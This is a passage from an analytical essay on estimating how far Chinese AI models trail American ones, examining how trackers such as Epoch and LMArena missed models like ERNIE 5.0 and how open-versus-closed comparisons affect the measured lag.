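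#### The lag in ability

The measured lag depends on the best Chinese model at each date, so omitting one model can change it a lot. Adding a missing Chinese model can shorten the lag but can't lengthen it, provided the other scores don't change.

Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is the clearest case of a missed model. The Decoder's *Ernie 5.0* reports that on 15 January 2026 it ranked first among Chinese models and eighth in the world on LMArena (the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena). Its score of 1,460 was about level with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Five months later, Epoch had no page for ERNIE 5.0.

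If Qwen3-Max was still the best Chinese model in mid-January, as it was in Epoch's December table, China was about nine months behind. If ERNIE 5.0 had matched GPT-5.1's score of 150.2, the lag would have been only two or three months. That is close to the largest effect one could reasonably expect from leaving out ERNIE 5.0, because people's votes are a poor guide to ability on hard tasks. ERNIE 5.0 might have scored below Qwen3-Max on Epoch's benchmarks, in which case leaving it out did not change the estimated lag.

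Comparing estimates from trackers with different coverage can't show how often Western databases miss Chinese models. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) put the American lead at less than three months, while Epoch's average since 2023 was seven months. The first figure covers a single quarter and comes from an index of seven tests, so most of the difference could be unrelated to which models each organisation included.

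A database is unlikely to miss a release as prominent as Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index after one day of testing, according to scaling01. It is more likely to miss strong closed models that few foreigners use. Comparisons between open and closed models leave these out of the open group by design. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, and that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model. A better model from ByteDance or Alibaba would have counted as closed if its developer had not released the weights. Now that Alibaba keeps its flagship closed, the lag of open models is becoming a less reliable measure of how far behind Chinese models are.
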